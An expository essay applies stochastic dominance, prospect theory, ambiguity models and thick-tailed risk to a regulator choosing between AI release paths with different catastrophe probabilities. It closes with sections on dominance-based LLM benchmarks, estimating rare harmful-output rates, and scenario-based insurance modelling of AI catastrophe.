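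In *Stochastic Dominance Analysis without the Independence Axiom*, Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2015) ask when a much wider class of preferences than rank-dependent utility respects dominance. They look for the part of a person's preferences that satisfies independence, the "expected utility core". A person prefers A to B in this core if they prefer A to B and continue to do so when both are mixed, in the same proportions, with any third prospect.

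A person with continuous preferences over a bounded range of outcomes dislikes every mean-preserving spread if and only if the core of those preferences is weakly risk-averse. It is therefore enough that the person prefers the sure mean of any gamble to the gamble itself, and still does when both are mixed with any third gamble in the same proportions. Weak risk aversion in the overall preferences is not enough, because it covers only gambles offered on their own.

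An equivalent test for smooth preferences builds on work by Machina in 1982. Near any prospect, the person ranks small changes approximately as an expected-utility maximiser would, using a "local" utility function that can differ from one prospect to the next. The person dislikes all spreads if and only if every local utility function is concave. For the person to respect second-order dominance between paths with different means as well, every local function must be both concave and increasing.

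With rank-dependent preferences and linear u, the slope of the local utility function at x is the slope of f at the probability of exceeding x. At prospect A, this is the slope of f at 0.99 for outcomes between −1000 and 0, at 0.495 for outcomes between 0 and 400, and at 0 for outcomes above 400. For local utility to be concave at every prospect, f must get steeper as p rises, which is again the condition that f be convex.

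Second-order dominance applies to a wider range of decision-makers than third-order dominance, which assumes prudence as well as risk aversion. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that, when outcomes include gains and losses and the weighting functions are smooth, a rank-dependent decision-maker who respects third-order dominance must be an expected-utility maximiser. The same holds for prospect theory.

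### A and B under prospect theory

Tversky and Kahneman's cumulative prospect theory counts outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, here 0, and weights the two sides separately. For gains it applies a weighting function to the chance of doing at least that well, and for losses to the chance of doing at least that badly. Both functions have the form

w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ),

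with estimated values of γ of 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. These functions exaggerate small probabilities, so people who follow them may buy both lottery tickets and insurance.

Suppose first that the developer values each unit of gain or loss equally. The developer gives B's 5% chance of 600 instead of 400 a weight of 13.2%, which adds 0.132 × 200, or about 26, to B's value. Doubling the chance of catastrophe raises its weight from 4.0% to 6.2%, which subtracts about 23, so the developer chooses B. Going from no risk to 1% would have subtracted about 40, more than the 26 added by the same upside.

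Tversky and Kahneman also found loss aversion, estimating that losses weigh about 2.25 times as much as equal gains. The extra catastrophe risk then counts as a loss of about 51, and the developer chooses A, as it would with any factor above about 1.16. Adding the curvature they estimated for the value of gains and losses changes neither choice.

A loss-averse developer who chooses A over B may still reject a dominating path in another comparison. Suppose a version of A moves five percentage points of probability from 400 to 200 and another five from 400 to 600. This is a mean-preserving spread of A, so A dominates it. But under the same weights, the better outcome adds about 26 to the spread's value and the worse one subtracts only about 5, so the developer prefers the spread. Loss aversion does not prevent this, because every changed outcome is a gain.

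These weights come from choices about money, and it is uncertain how well they describe attitudes to a 1% or 2% chance of catastrophe. Tversky and Kahneman warn that people may greatly overweight very small probabilities or ignore them. A developer who ignored both the 1% and the 2% would choose B for its better upside, however loss-averse they were.

### Which developers must reject B

The result covers every strongly risk-averse developer, whether or not they maximise expected utility. Weak risk aversion, which means preferring the mean of a gamble for certain to the gamble itself, is not enough. A regulator therefore needs evidence of strong risk aversion, and insurance choices can provide some. Maccheroni, Marinacci and colleagues (2023), in *Risk Aversion and Insurance Propensity*, compare an insurance policy with a payment that has the same price and the same probability of each payout,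 but does not depend on the buyer's loss. Weakly risk-averse people are those who always favour the insurance when it covers the whole loss. Strongly risk-averse people also favour it when it covers only a share of the loss.

The test does not require fairly priced insurance. Côté, Wang and Wu (2025) show in *Risk-insurance parity* that it can use a single policy, with one premium and one share of the loss covered (half, for example), as long as preferences are continuous and the person favours the policy for every possible risk. They also define two attitudes between weak and strong risk aversion, based on policies with only a deductible or only a payout limit. No regulator can test every risk, but if a developer chose the unconnected payment even once, that would show it is not strongly risk-averse.

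Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues consider a firm that does not maximise expected utility but follows its shareholders' preferences whenever they all agree. Similarly, suppose every member of a company's board is a risk-averse expected-utility maximiser who judges releases by social benefit. If the company follows the board's preferences whenever all members agree, it ranks A at least as high as B, even if its other decisions violate independence.

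The result does not cover weakly risk-averse developers who discount the second percentage point of catastrophe risk, people who follow prospect theory, or developers who seek risk because limited liability caps their own losses. Some of them will choose A anyway, but a regulator who wants to forbid the rest from choosing B has to argue that their way of weighing risks should not decide a release when other people would bear the catastrophe.

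## When the probabilities of catastrophe are uncertain

The claim that A and B have the same expected benefit depends on their probabilities of catastrophe, and nobody can count the catastrophes of an unreleased system. If B's chance of catastrophe is actually 1.5% instead of 2%, its mean is 193 units of social benefit instead of 188, and A no longer dominates it.

### How much riskier B has to be

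Let q be B's probability of catastrophe. If q changes, B's probability of the outcome 0 changes by the same amount in the opposite direction, while its chances of 400 and 600 stay at 44.5% and 5%. A's probability of catastrophe stays at 1%, and its mean stays at 188.

| q | Mean of B | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 203 | B first-order dominates A |
| 1% | 198 | B first-order dominates A |
| 1.5% | 193 | unranked |
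| 2% | 188 | A second-order dominates B |
| 3% | 178 | A second-order dominates B |

When q is at most 1%, B is no more likely than A to end in catastrophe and still has the 5% chance of 600, so everyone who prefers more benefit to less chooses B. When q is between 1% and 2%, B has the higher mean but is more likely to end in catastrophe, so neither path dominates the other. When q is 2% or more, A's advantage in expected shortfall is 1000 × (q − 0.01) at targets from 0 to 400 and falls by 10 as the target rises from 400 to 600. The advantage never becomes negative, so A dominates.

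Each developer has a personal threshold for q. With s₁ for the average slope of utility between −1000 and 0, and s₃ for the slope between 400 and 600, a developer prefers A when

q > 1% + 1% × (s₃/s₁).

The threshold is 2% for a developer with linear utility, about 1.35% for one with exponential utility and α = 0.001, and barely above 1% for one with exponential utility and α = 0.01. A regulator who knew the developer's utility function could therefore tolerate a fairly large error in q. Without that knowledge, the regulator has to show that q is at least 2%.

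Suppose that a flaw in the underlying system might make both releases more dangerous. A's chance of catastrophe is then p and B's is p plus one percentage point. Both means are 198 − 1000p, and the difference in expected utility is 10(s₁ − s₃), as before. This difference doesn't depend on p, so A dominates B whether p is 0.1% or 20%. At 20% both means are slightly negative, and a risk-averse developer would rather release nothing, but A is still the better of the two. Estimates of the danger from AI differ by far more than one percentage point, but this matters less here because the ranking depends only on the gap between the two paths' chances of catastrophe.

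The gap has to be measured in percentage points. At p = 1%, "B is one point riskier" and "B is twice as risky" mean the same thing. But if B always doubles A's risk, the gap is only half a point when p = 0.5%, and the paths are unranked.

### Ambiguity and the Ellsberg urn

A developer who can't decide between several values of p and q faces ambiguity, meaning uncertainty about which probabilities are correct. Daniel Ellsberg showed in 1961 why ambiguity may need to be treated differently from ordinary risk. *The von Neumann/Morgenstern Approach to Ambiguity* (Dumav and Stinchcombe, 2013) describes a version of his example with an urn of 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are green or blue in unknown proportions. A correct bet on the colour of a ball drawn at random pays $1,000.

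Most people would rather bet on red than on green, which suggests they think green has a probability below one-third. But most would also rather bet on "green or blue" than on "red or blue", which suggests they think green's probability is above one-third. No single set of probabilities fits both choices. In each case, people prefer the bet with a known chance of winning, which is 30 in 90 for red and 60 in 90 for "green or blue".

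One response is to use several probability models, each of which assigns a probability to every outcome of every path. *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1989) gives conditions under which a person values an option by its lowest expected utility across the models. This rule, called maxmin expected utility, explains the choices people make in the urn example. In the worst case, a bet on green never wins and a bet on "red or blue" wins a third of the time, so the bets with known chances rank higher under the rule.

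Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, propose a less extreme rule. The decision-maker gives each model i a weight μᵢ, passes the expected utility under that model through an increasing function φ, and takes the average:

V = Σ μᵢ φ(Eᵢ[u(X)]).

If φ is a straight line, only the average probabilities matter and the person is an ordinary expected-utility maximiser. If φ is concave, the person dislikes mean-preserving spreads in expected utility across models, which is how Klibanoff and colleagues define ambiguity aversion. Maxmin is the limit as that aversion becomes infinite.

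### Dominance in every model

If A second-order dominates B in every model, then Eᵢ[u(A)] ≥ Eᵢ[u(B)] for every model i and every increasing, concave u, so none of these ways of handling ambiguity can reverse the ranking.

For averaging, multiply each inequality by its weight and add them up:

Σ μᵢ Eᵢ[u(A)] ≥ Σ μᵢ Eᵢ[u(B)].

The weights can be anything, as long as none is negative. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* proves the same point for forecasts that consist of a set of distributions: a preference that holds for every distribution in the set also holds for every mixture of them. (*Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) uses this to show that narrowing the set keeps every existing preference.)

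For maxmin, let k be the model in which A does worst. Then

minᵢ Eᵢ[u(A)] = Eₖ[u(A)] ≥ Eₖ[u(B)] ≥ minᵢ Eᵢ[u(B)].

The last step holds because B's expected utility in model k can't be lower than its lowest value in any model.

For smooth ambiguity preferences, φ is increasing, so φ(Eᵢ[u(A)]) ≥ φ(Eᵢ[u(B)]) in every model, and the weighted average across models is at least as high for A as for B. This argument does not require φ to be concave, so it also covers people who enjoy ambiguity.

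The result also extends to some developers who do not maximise expected utility even when the probabilities are known. *A Rank-Dependent Theory for Decision under Risk and Ambiguity* (Laeven and Stadje, 2023) combines rank-dependent utility with a cautious choice among models, in which less plausible models carry a penalty. If utility is concave and the weighting function is convex, A has at least as high a rank-dependent value as B in every model. Averaging these values, applying the penalties and taking the minimum all preserve that order.

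In *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010) call a choice objectively rational if the decision-maker can convince others that it is right. They represent this as higher expected utility in every model, a rule they take from Truman Bewley. A choice is subjectively rational if others cannot convince the decision-maker that it is wrong, which they represent by maxmin. Their Consistency axiom requires every objectively rational preference to be subjectively rational too. If B is at least one point riskier in every model, a regulator can therefore defend A to a developer who shares neither the regulator's utility function nor its views on which model is most plausible.

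Whether to release anything is harder to settle. Another axiom, Caution, favours a sure outcome unless the uncertain option is at least as good in every model. For a developer whose utility is linear, A is better than releasing nothing only if p is below 19.8%. Under Caution, this developer releases nothing if p is above 19.8% in even one model.

Maxmin is easy to apply when the same model is worst for everyone. An investor can then plan against that model alone, an earlier result that *Cost-efficient Payoffs under Model Ambiguity* (2022) extends to include cases in which "worst" means worst by second-order dominance. In the example with a shared flaw, the worst model is the one with the highest p.

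### What an average can hide

One option can dominate another on average without dominating it in every model. Suppose A's chance of catastrophe is known to be 1%, while B's is equally likely to be 0.5% or 3.5%. B's average chance is 2%, so its average distribution matches the original example, and A dominates it. But in the model where B's chance is 0.5%, B first-order dominates A.

A developer who has to decide today, and cares only about average probabilities, should choose A. Ambiguity-averse developers should choose it too, since A's expected utility is the same in both models and B's varies. But if the developer can find out which model is right before deciding, the best plan is to release B if q is 0.5% and A if it is 3.5%. The distribution of outcomes under this plan is:

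| Path | −1000 | 0 | 400 | 600 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A now | 1% | 49.5% | 49.5% | – | 188 |
| Learn, then choose | 0.75% | 49.75% | 47% | 2.5% | 195.5 |

If learning is free, the plan first-order dominates choosing A now. A developer with linear utility would give up as much as 7.5 units of benefit for the information, compared with about 8.6 for a developer with exponential utility and α = 0.001, and about 29 for one with α = 0.01. The most cautious developer values the information most because it lowers the chance of catastrophe as well as raising the mean.

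Partial evidence can also end the agreement on A. Let w be the probability the developer assigns to q being 0.5%. The average risk of B is then 3.5% − 3% × w. Risk-averse developers who judge B by this average all choose A if w is at most one-half, and all choose B if w is at least five-sixths. In between, they disagree. Since w starts at exactly one-half here, even the slightest evidence in B's favour leaves the pair unranked.

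One release of B without a catastrophe would be weak evidence, raising w only from 50% to 50.8%. *Model and Predictive Uncertainty* (Denti and Pomatto, 2022) gives a foundation for smooth ambiguity preferences and studies the special case in which the decision-maker believes that data can reveal the true probabilities. That belief is reasonable for an urn from which one can draw repeatedly. But a developer cannot repeat a catastrophic release, so most of the useful evidence has to come from tests before release.

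### Ambiguity about the cautious path

Ambiguity aversion favours A when B's risk is uncertain, but it can favour B when the uncertainty is about A. Suppose A relies on a new safeguard that either prevents every catastrophe or does nothing, with even odds. A's chance of catastrophe is then 0 or 2%, while B's is known to be 2%. On average A's risk is 1%, and A dominates B as before.

Extreme caution about probabilities nevertheless leads a maxmin developer to choose B, the path with twice the average risk of catastrophe. In A's worst case, the safeguard does nothing, so both paths have a 2% chance of catastrophe and only B has a chance of 600. The developer chooses B under every increasing utility function with a higher value at 600 than at 400, so greater risk aversion does not change the choice.

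We can use the smooth rule to calculate how much ambiguity aversion this reversal requires. In an equivalent version of the rule, given by Klibanoff and colleagues, the developer finds the sure outcome it would accept in place of a path under each model, then takes the expected utility of these sure outcomes using a second utility function v. For the exponential developer with α = 0.001, A is worth 178 if the safeguard works and 138 if it does not, while B is worth 145 in both cases. If v is also exponential, the developer switches to B only when v's coefficient reaches about 0.096, nearly 100 times the developer's ordinary risk aversion. A developer with that much ambiguity aversion would accept a sure 7 in place of two equally likely models, one worth 0 and the other 400.

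With linear u, however, any ambiguity aversion makes the developer prefer B, because A is worth 198 or 178 depending on the model, while B is worth 188 in both. Second-order dominance on average allowed this developer to be indifferent between A and B.

Ambiguity-averse people behave as if the models in which they do badly were more likely than they think. Asano and Osaki (2017), in *Portfolio Allocation Problems between Risky and Ambiguous Assets*, show that the adjusted weights are the original ones multiplied by the slope of φ at each model's expected utility and rescaled to add up to one. They study an investor who divides money between an asset with known probabilities and an ambiguous one. Ambiguity aversion reduces the holding of the ambiguous asset if first-order dominance ranks the asset's possible return distributions and the investor's relative risk aversion is at most 1. Without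 such conditions, the investor may want more of the asset in the models that receive extra weight, and ambiguity aversion then increases the holding.

A regulator who sees a developer choose B may not be able to tell why. Klibanoff and colleagues point out that the set of probabilities in the maxmin model can reflect both what a person believes and how much they dislike ambiguity. A developer who considers a 2% risk for A may have evidence that the safeguard could fail, or may be cautious about anything new. The regulator could address the first concern by testing the safeguard.

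### Why ranges of risk are not enough

Evaluators may report a range for each path, such as a 1–3% chance of catastrophe for A and 2–4% for B. A looks better at both ends. But these ranges fit two models that point in opposite directions:

| Model | Risk of A | Risk of B | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 4% | A second-order dominates B |
| 2 | 3% | 2% | B first-order dominates A |

Dumav and Stinchcombe define second-order dominance between sets of distributions by comparing the sets' lowest expected utilities, and then their highest, for every increasing concave utility function. Their order ranks A above B because A's worst case is better than B's worst case and A's best case is better than B's best. *Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst* (2024) proposes a similar rule for a single utility function, which ranks one option above another only when an optimistic and a pessimistic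 evaluation agree. The paper presents the rule as able to rank more pairs of options than one that requires every model to agree, but with less conviction.

A developer who gives model 2 a weight of 90% puts the average risk at 2.8% for A and 2.2% for B, and should choose B. To reject B for every set of weights, the regulator has to know how the two risks vary together, which separate ranges for each risk do not show.

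### Dominance with incomplete probabilities

Liesiö, Xu and Kuosmanen (2020), in *Portfolio Diversification based on Stochastic Dominance under Incomplete Probability Information*, provide a practical method for applying the requirement of dominance in every model. They list the possible states of the world, record each option's outcome in each state, and choose a set of possible probability distributions over the states. One option dominates another if its expected shortfall is no larger than the other's at every target under every distribution in the set.

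One way to describe A and B by states is:

| State | A | B | Estimated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| both paths end in catastrophe | −1000 | −1000 | 1% |
| only B ends in catastrophe | 0 | −1000 | 1% |
| neither has any benefit | 0 | 0 | 48.5% |
| both succeed | 400 | 400 | 44.5% |
| B succeeds exceptionally | 400 | 600 | 5% |

Liesiö and colleagues prove that dominance needs to be checked only at the corners of the set of probability vectors, even when the set contains infinitely many. The set can have any shape, and the corners are those of the smallest convex set that contains it. At a fixed target, the difference in expected shortfall is linear in the probabilities. A linear function reaches its lowest value at a corner, so if A passes at every corner, it passes everywhere in the set.

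If the set contains every possible probability vector, its corners are the vectors that make one state certain. A then dominates B only if it does at least as well in every state. A fails this condition because B does better in the last state, where it gives 600. When nothing is known about the probabilities, dominance can therefore rank almost no deployment paths.

Very little information is needed to restore the ranking of A and B, though. Let r be the probability that only B ends in catastrophe and s the probability that B succeeds exceptionally. A dominates B if 1000r is at least 200s, or r ≥ s/5. Suppose a regulator knows only that this condition holds. The set of probabilities that satisfy it has five corners. Four of them make one of the first four states certain, and A does at least as well as B in each of those states. At the fifth, r is one-sixth and s is five-sixths, so the means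 are equal and B is a spread of A. A therefore dominates B at all five corners. The regulator doesn't need to know how likely a shared catastrophe or an ordinary success is, only that a catastrophe specific to B is at least one-fifth as likely as an exceptional success.

The estimates in the table only just meet this condition, since 1% is exactly a fifth of 5%. If the regulator allows every estimate to be wrong by 20% in either direction, as in one of the sets that Liesiö and colleagues propose, r could be 0.8% and s could be 6%, and A would no longer dominate B. For A to dominate throughout such a set, the estimate of r has to be at least 1.5%, because 0.8 × 1.5% is a fifth of 6%. At 1.5%, B's estimated mean is 183. Robust dominance generally fails for this reason when two paths have equal estimated means, so the safer path needs a somewhat higher estimated mean as a margin for error.

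When the state probabilities are known, second-order dominance depends only on each path's own distribution of outcomes, but when they are uncertain, it also depends on whether the same events would cause catastrophe on both paths. A regulator who uses the method therefore has to say which failures paths A and B share.

Liesiö and colleagues tested their method on 49 American industry portfolios between 1927 and 2015. Each month they chose the portfolio with the highest average return among those that dominated the market over the previous year, and checked whether it also dominated the market in the following month. It did so in 14% of months when they treated every past day as equally likely, and in 32% when they allowed the probabilities to vary but required each day to keep at least 90% of its equal share. The second approach was more reliable, but it reduced the average return above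 the market's from 6.1% to 4.1% a year.

### Newer robust versions

Darinka Dentcheva and Andrzej Ruszczyński introduced robust second-order dominance in 2010, and later work has mostly looked at which distributions to include. Mei, Liu and Chen (2021), in *Distributionally robust second-order stochastic dominance constrained optimization with Wasserstein distance*, include every distribution within a given Wasserstein distance of the data. Turning one distribution into another means moving probability, and the Wasserstein distance between them is the smallest possible total of the amount moved multiplied by how far it moves.

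Moving half a percentage point of A's probability from 0 to −1000 changes its distribution by a distance of 0.005 × 1000 = 5. Lowering A's good outcome from 400 to about 390 changes it by the same distance. A regulator who allows for a distance of 5 therefore allows for either a catastrophe risk 50% higher than estimated or a good outcome worth 2.5% less than estimated. The regulator may find one of these errors much more plausible than the other, but the distance does not reflect that.

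Testing dominance over so many distributions takes a lot of computation. Mei and colleagues develop approximations that bound the exact answer from above and below, while Peng and Delage (2024) provide an exact algorithm in *Data-Driven Optimization with Distributionally Robust Second Order Stochastic Dominance Constraints*. In their resource-allocation tests, with a well-chosen distance, the method beats the reference strategy and meets the dominance requirement acceptably often on new data. Xu (2024), in *Testing out-of-sample portfolio performance using second-order stochastic dominance constrained optimization approach*, measures how strongly one portfolio dominates another, in order to find rankings that are likely to hold on new data.

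Another approach replaces all the models with a single cautious one. *Model Aggregation for Risk Evaluation and Robust Optimization* (Mao, Wang and Wu, 2022) constructs the least risky distribution that is at least as risky as every model in the set. When risk is ranked by second-order dominance, this distribution's expected shortfall at each target is the largest that any model gives.

Suppose two teams evaluate the same release, and one expects the outcomes of path A while the other expects those of path C. The combined distribution has a 2% chance of −1000, a 48.5% chance of about 21 and a 49.5% chance of 400. It has C's higher chance of catastrophe and A's unreliable benefits, and its mean is still 188. The exponential developer with α = 0.002 values the release at about 117 under either team's model, but at only 90 under the combined one. Mao and colleagues prove that their approach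 is never less cautious than using the worst model. Its advantage is that the same distribution works for every risk-averse developer, so the regulator does not have to work out which model each would find worst.

### A danger that lasts for years

The discussion so far has assumed that catastrophe is a single event. If a release creates a danger that continues from year to year, uncertainty about its size raises the expected chance of long-run survival. For example, that chance is higher if the yearly risk is equally likely to be 0 or 2%, and never changes, than if it is known to be 1%.

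| Years | Survival, known 1% | Survival, 0 or 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% |
| 10 | 90% | 91% |
| 50 | 61% | 68% |
| 100 | 37% | 57% |

If the yearly risk of catastrophe is h, the chance of surviving T years is (1 − h)^T. This function is convex in h when T is more than 1, so by Jensen's inequality its average over several values of h is higher than its value at the average h. Over 100 years, the chance of survival is 13% if the yearly risk is 2% and 100% if the risk is 0. The average of these is about 57%, while a yearly risk of 1% gives a survival chance of about 37%.

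Survival is also evidence about the risk. After 50 safe years, the probability that the yearly risk is 2% has fallen from one-half to about 27%, so the expected risk for the next year is 0.53%. After 100 safe years, the expected risk is 0.23%. It falls because people have learned more about the system, as the planner does in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, not because the system has become safer.

The effect depends on the danger persisting from year to year. If the risk is 0 or 2% independently each year, a safe year provides no evidence about the next one, and the probability of surviving 100 years is again 37%.

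If benefit is the number of years survived, the uncertain risk first-order dominates the known one, because it gives at least as high a chance of surviving to every horizon. Everyone who wants to survive longer and judges by average probabilities should prefer it. A maxmin developer prefers the known risk, since its 37% chance of surviving a century is better than the 13% in the uncertain path's worst model. If dominance has to hold in every model, neither path dominates the other.

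The difference can be large. In Jones's simple model of growth and extinction, a planner with log utility runs the AI for 40 years when the yearly risk is known to be 1%. If the risk is instead 0 or 2% with even odds, the planner never turns it off, because consumption grows without limit if the AI is harmless and the total risk of extinction cannot exceed 50%. A planner with γ = 2, whose utility has a ceiling, runs the AI for 4.5 years in the first case and about 5 in the second. Using the average yearly risk in a long-run calculation understates the chance of survival, but how much this matters depends on how the planner values very large gains.

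### When expected losses are infinite

Uncertainty about the shape of a distribution can even make the expected loss from catastrophe infinite, as the economist Martin Weitzman showed in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). He called this result the dismal theorem.

Suppose outcomes on the benefit scale follow a normal distribution with mean 188 and standard deviation σ. A developer with exponential utility and risk aversion α would value this gamble the same as a sure 188 − ασ²/2. With α = 0.001, this is 168 if σ is 200 and −312 if σ is 1000. If the developer does not know σ, expected utility depends on the average of e^(α²σ²/2) over the possible values of σ. This expression grows faster than any power of σ, so if the probability of a large σ falls only as a power of σ, the average is infinite and expected utility is minus infinity for every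 α above zero.

Estimating σ from limited data commonly produces such a distribution. Under standard assumptions, the estimated distribution of outcomes is then a Student t distribution, whose tails are much thicker than those of the normal. Weitzman applied the argument to the logarithm of future consumption. With constant relative risk aversion, marginal utility rises without limit as consumption approaches zero, and society should be willing to give up almost anything today for one more certain unit of future consumption.

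Second-order dominance still works for paths with thick tails if the mean is finite, because expected shortfalls are then finite too. But developers with exponential utility have an expected utility of minus infinity on every such path, as they did with thick-tailed background noise, so they can no longer object to choosing one of these paths over another.

If the mean loss is infinite, the test fails. Suppose the loss from a catastrophe is at least 1000 and exceeds any larger amount x with probability 1000/x. The mean of these losses is infinite. An increasing concave function that is not constant falls at least as fast as a straight line at the bottom of the scale, so every risk-averse developer has an expected utility of minus infinity, whether the chance of catastrophe is 1% or 2%. It is also meaningless to say that two paths have the same expected benefit. Mao and colleagues note that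 the link between second-order dominance and mean-preserving spreads requires a finite mean, while first-order dominance works for any distribution. A regulator could still reject a release that is just a less careful version of A, but could not reject B.

A rule based on the accumulated difference between the distribution functions, instead of on the two infinite shortfalls, would reject any release that raised the risk of catastrophe by one in a billion, however large its benefits. This is because the difference is infinite at every target if B is even slightly more likely to end in catastrophe.

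Critics of the dismal theorem mostly question its assumptions. William Nordhaus replied that it holds only in the special case of very thick tails and a utility function that gives unlimited weight to consumption near zero. Robert Pindyck argued that unlimited marginal utility makes little sense. Once marginal utility has an upper bound, willingness to pay is finite, and a thin-tailed distribution can even justify spending more than a thick-tailed one. Weitzman accepted that some bound is necessary, for example one based on the value of human survival, but thought the answer would depend heavily on that bound, which nobody knows.

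The benefit scale for A, B and C already has such a bound, because the worst outcome is −1000. If catastrophic losses instead follow the earlier thick-tailed distribution up to some cap, their average is about 7,900 with a cap of one million and about 14,800 with a cap of one billion. Raising the cap a thousandfold therefore makes a catastrophe nearly twice as bad for a developer with linear utility, but it matters far more to one with exponential utility. A still dominates B at any cap of 1000 or more, because B's extra percentage point of catastrophe risk then lowers its expected benefit by at least 10 units, while its chance of exceptional success adds only 10.

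## What can be measured about the catastrophe tail

A regulator applying the second-order test to two real releases would need to know how likely each level of social benefit is on each path. For A and B, it is enough to know how much more likely a catastrophe is on B and how much more likely an exceptional success is. Evaluators can measure a great deal about AI models, but they mostly measure the quality of individual answers.

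### Dominance tests on model scores

Researchers already apply second-order dominance to language models, with test scores in place of social outcomes. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2023) treats a model's score on a randomly chosen prompt as the uncertain outcome. One model dominates another if its average score over its worst 1% of answers is at least as high as the other's, and likewise for the worst 2%, the worst 50% and every other share. This is equivalent to comparing expected shortfalls at every target. For example, the worst 2% of outcomes average −500 for A and −1000 for B.

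Nitsure and colleagues compared 12 models on 5,000 instructions, using eight automatic measures of answer quality. Flan-T5 ranked sixth by the share of comparisons it won, a common leaderboard statistic, but close to last in the dominance rankings, because they also count how bad its worst answers are. In another experiment, five models each completed about 20,000 prompts ten times, and an automatic classifier scored the results for toxicity. MosaicML's MPT 30B came first, and among the three Llama 2 models, the larger ones produced more toxic text.

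A finite sample cannot easily confirm that one model is at least as good as another for every share of its worst answers, so Nitsure and colleagues relax the test. One version, a form of almost stochastic dominance, allows violations up to a chosen tolerance. Another, relative dominance, averages each model's violation ratio against all the others and ranks the models by that average. Relative dominance always produces a ranking, and with only two models it ranks the one with the smaller violation first.

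The relaxed tests give rare disasters very little weight. To calculate the violation ratio, Nitsure and colleagues square the gap between two models at each share of cases and add up the results. A 1% or 2% chance of catastrophe affects only a small range of shares. By this measure, C almost dominates A, with a violation ratio of about 0.1%, compared with 24% by the measure used earlier. The smallest tolerance in their experiments is 8%, so C would pass despite having twice A's chance of catastrophe.

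Their way of combining several measures also hides how bad a catastrophe is, because it replaces each score with its percentile among all the models' scores. On percentiles, A dominates B whether the catastrophe is at −1000 or −100. But at −100, B's mean on the original scale is 9 units higher than A's, so A does not dominate B on that scale.

*Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking* (2024) extends the tests to several measures at once. *SHARP* (2026) reports that models with similar average scores for social harm differ greatly on their worst 5% of prompts, which strengthens the case for looking at the tail.

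*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses first-order dominance to train a model rather than to rank finished ones. The standard method limits the average harm score of a model's answers. The paper's method rewards the model for having lower harm scores than a reference model across the whole distribution, with optional extra weight on the worst answers. In tests on a model with 3 billion parameters, 88% to 97% of answers were safe, depending on the weighting, compared with 93% for the standard method. The 97% came from a version that counts only the worst answers. The scorer that judged these answers had also guided the training, but most versions that emphasised bad answers won more often than they lost on a separate benchmark with a different judge.

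All these tests rank the scores that models received on a particular set of prompts. A toxic or dangerous answer is not a social catastrophe, and the scores do not measure what happens when someone acts on it. The rarest failures may not appear in the sample.

### How many trials a rare failure needs

Suppose a system passes n independent trials without a failure. If its failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance is 5%:

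(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

It takes about 300 trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1%, and about 30,000 to show that it is below 1 in 10,000. At any higher rate, that many trials would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

A's 1% chance of catastrophe is for the whole release, which may involve billions of requests. If a release handles N requests, each with the same small, independent chance of causing the catastrophe, that chance has to be below about 0.01/N to keep the total below 1%. Setting 3/n equal to 0.01/N gives n = 300N, so evaluators would have to run 300 trials for every request the release will handle. They could count whole releases as trials instead, but would need about 300 releases without a catastrophe.

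Better sampling methods can reduce these numbers. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, but to 74% at least once in 10,000 attempts. It initially gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but to more after 1,000 attempts per request. A comparison based on a few answers can therefore rank two models in the wrong order.

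To avoid drawing so many samples, Angell and colleagues alter the model's internal activations so that harmful answers become more common. They then sample k answers from the altered model and estimate the original model's failure rate as

(1/k) × Σ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] × h(xᵢ),

where p(xᵢ) and q(xᵢ) are the probabilities that the original and altered models give answer xᵢ, and h(xᵢ) is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely to give a certain harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, the method can estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000. It works only for failures that the altered model produces and the automatic judge recognises.

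Even a precise estimate may not apply outside the test. When Angell and colleagues reworded a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated rate of harmful answers from the model Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19%. They could use a sample of requests to predict the highest failure rates among new ones, but both sets came from the same collection. Users of a released model may ask very different things, and some will search for wordings that make it fail.

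Large failures may also be impossible to predict from small ones. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) presents a mathematical model in which losses are zero until some parameter, such as computing power or the intensity of attacks, crosses a critical value, then jump. Tests below that value would give no warning. The model includes no estimates for real systems, so it illustrates a possibility without showing how likely it is.

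### Scenarios and insurance models

When frequencies are unavailable, analysts can describe possible catastrophes and estimate how likely each one is. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a systematic way to do this. It follows the precedent of the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, which asks insurers to estimate their losses from imaginary attacks. One scenario describes a car bomb spreading radioactive caesium in Atlanta and specifies the street corner and wind speed.

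Under the proposal, one team writes a detailed story of an AI catastrophe. A separate group of underwriters estimates how many times a year such an event would happen, λ, and the average loss each time, ξ. The expected yearly loss from that scenario is λ × ξ. An agency adds this to the estimates for other scenarios and for events that have already happened, publishes the total and commissions another story. Because the underwriters don't write the stories, they can give a vivid but far-fetched one a low probability.

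Carpenter and colleagues model losses as a jump process, in which catastrophes arrive at random at a constant average rate λ and cause losses of random size with mean ξ. They compare their method with that of an analyst who does not write scenarios and notices a given danger with probability π. This analyst underestimates the expected yearly loss by (1 − π)λξ, which is 0.8 units if λ is 0.1% a year, ξ is 1000 and π is 20%. The calculation assumes that the underwriters are right on average, which nobody can check for events that have never happened.

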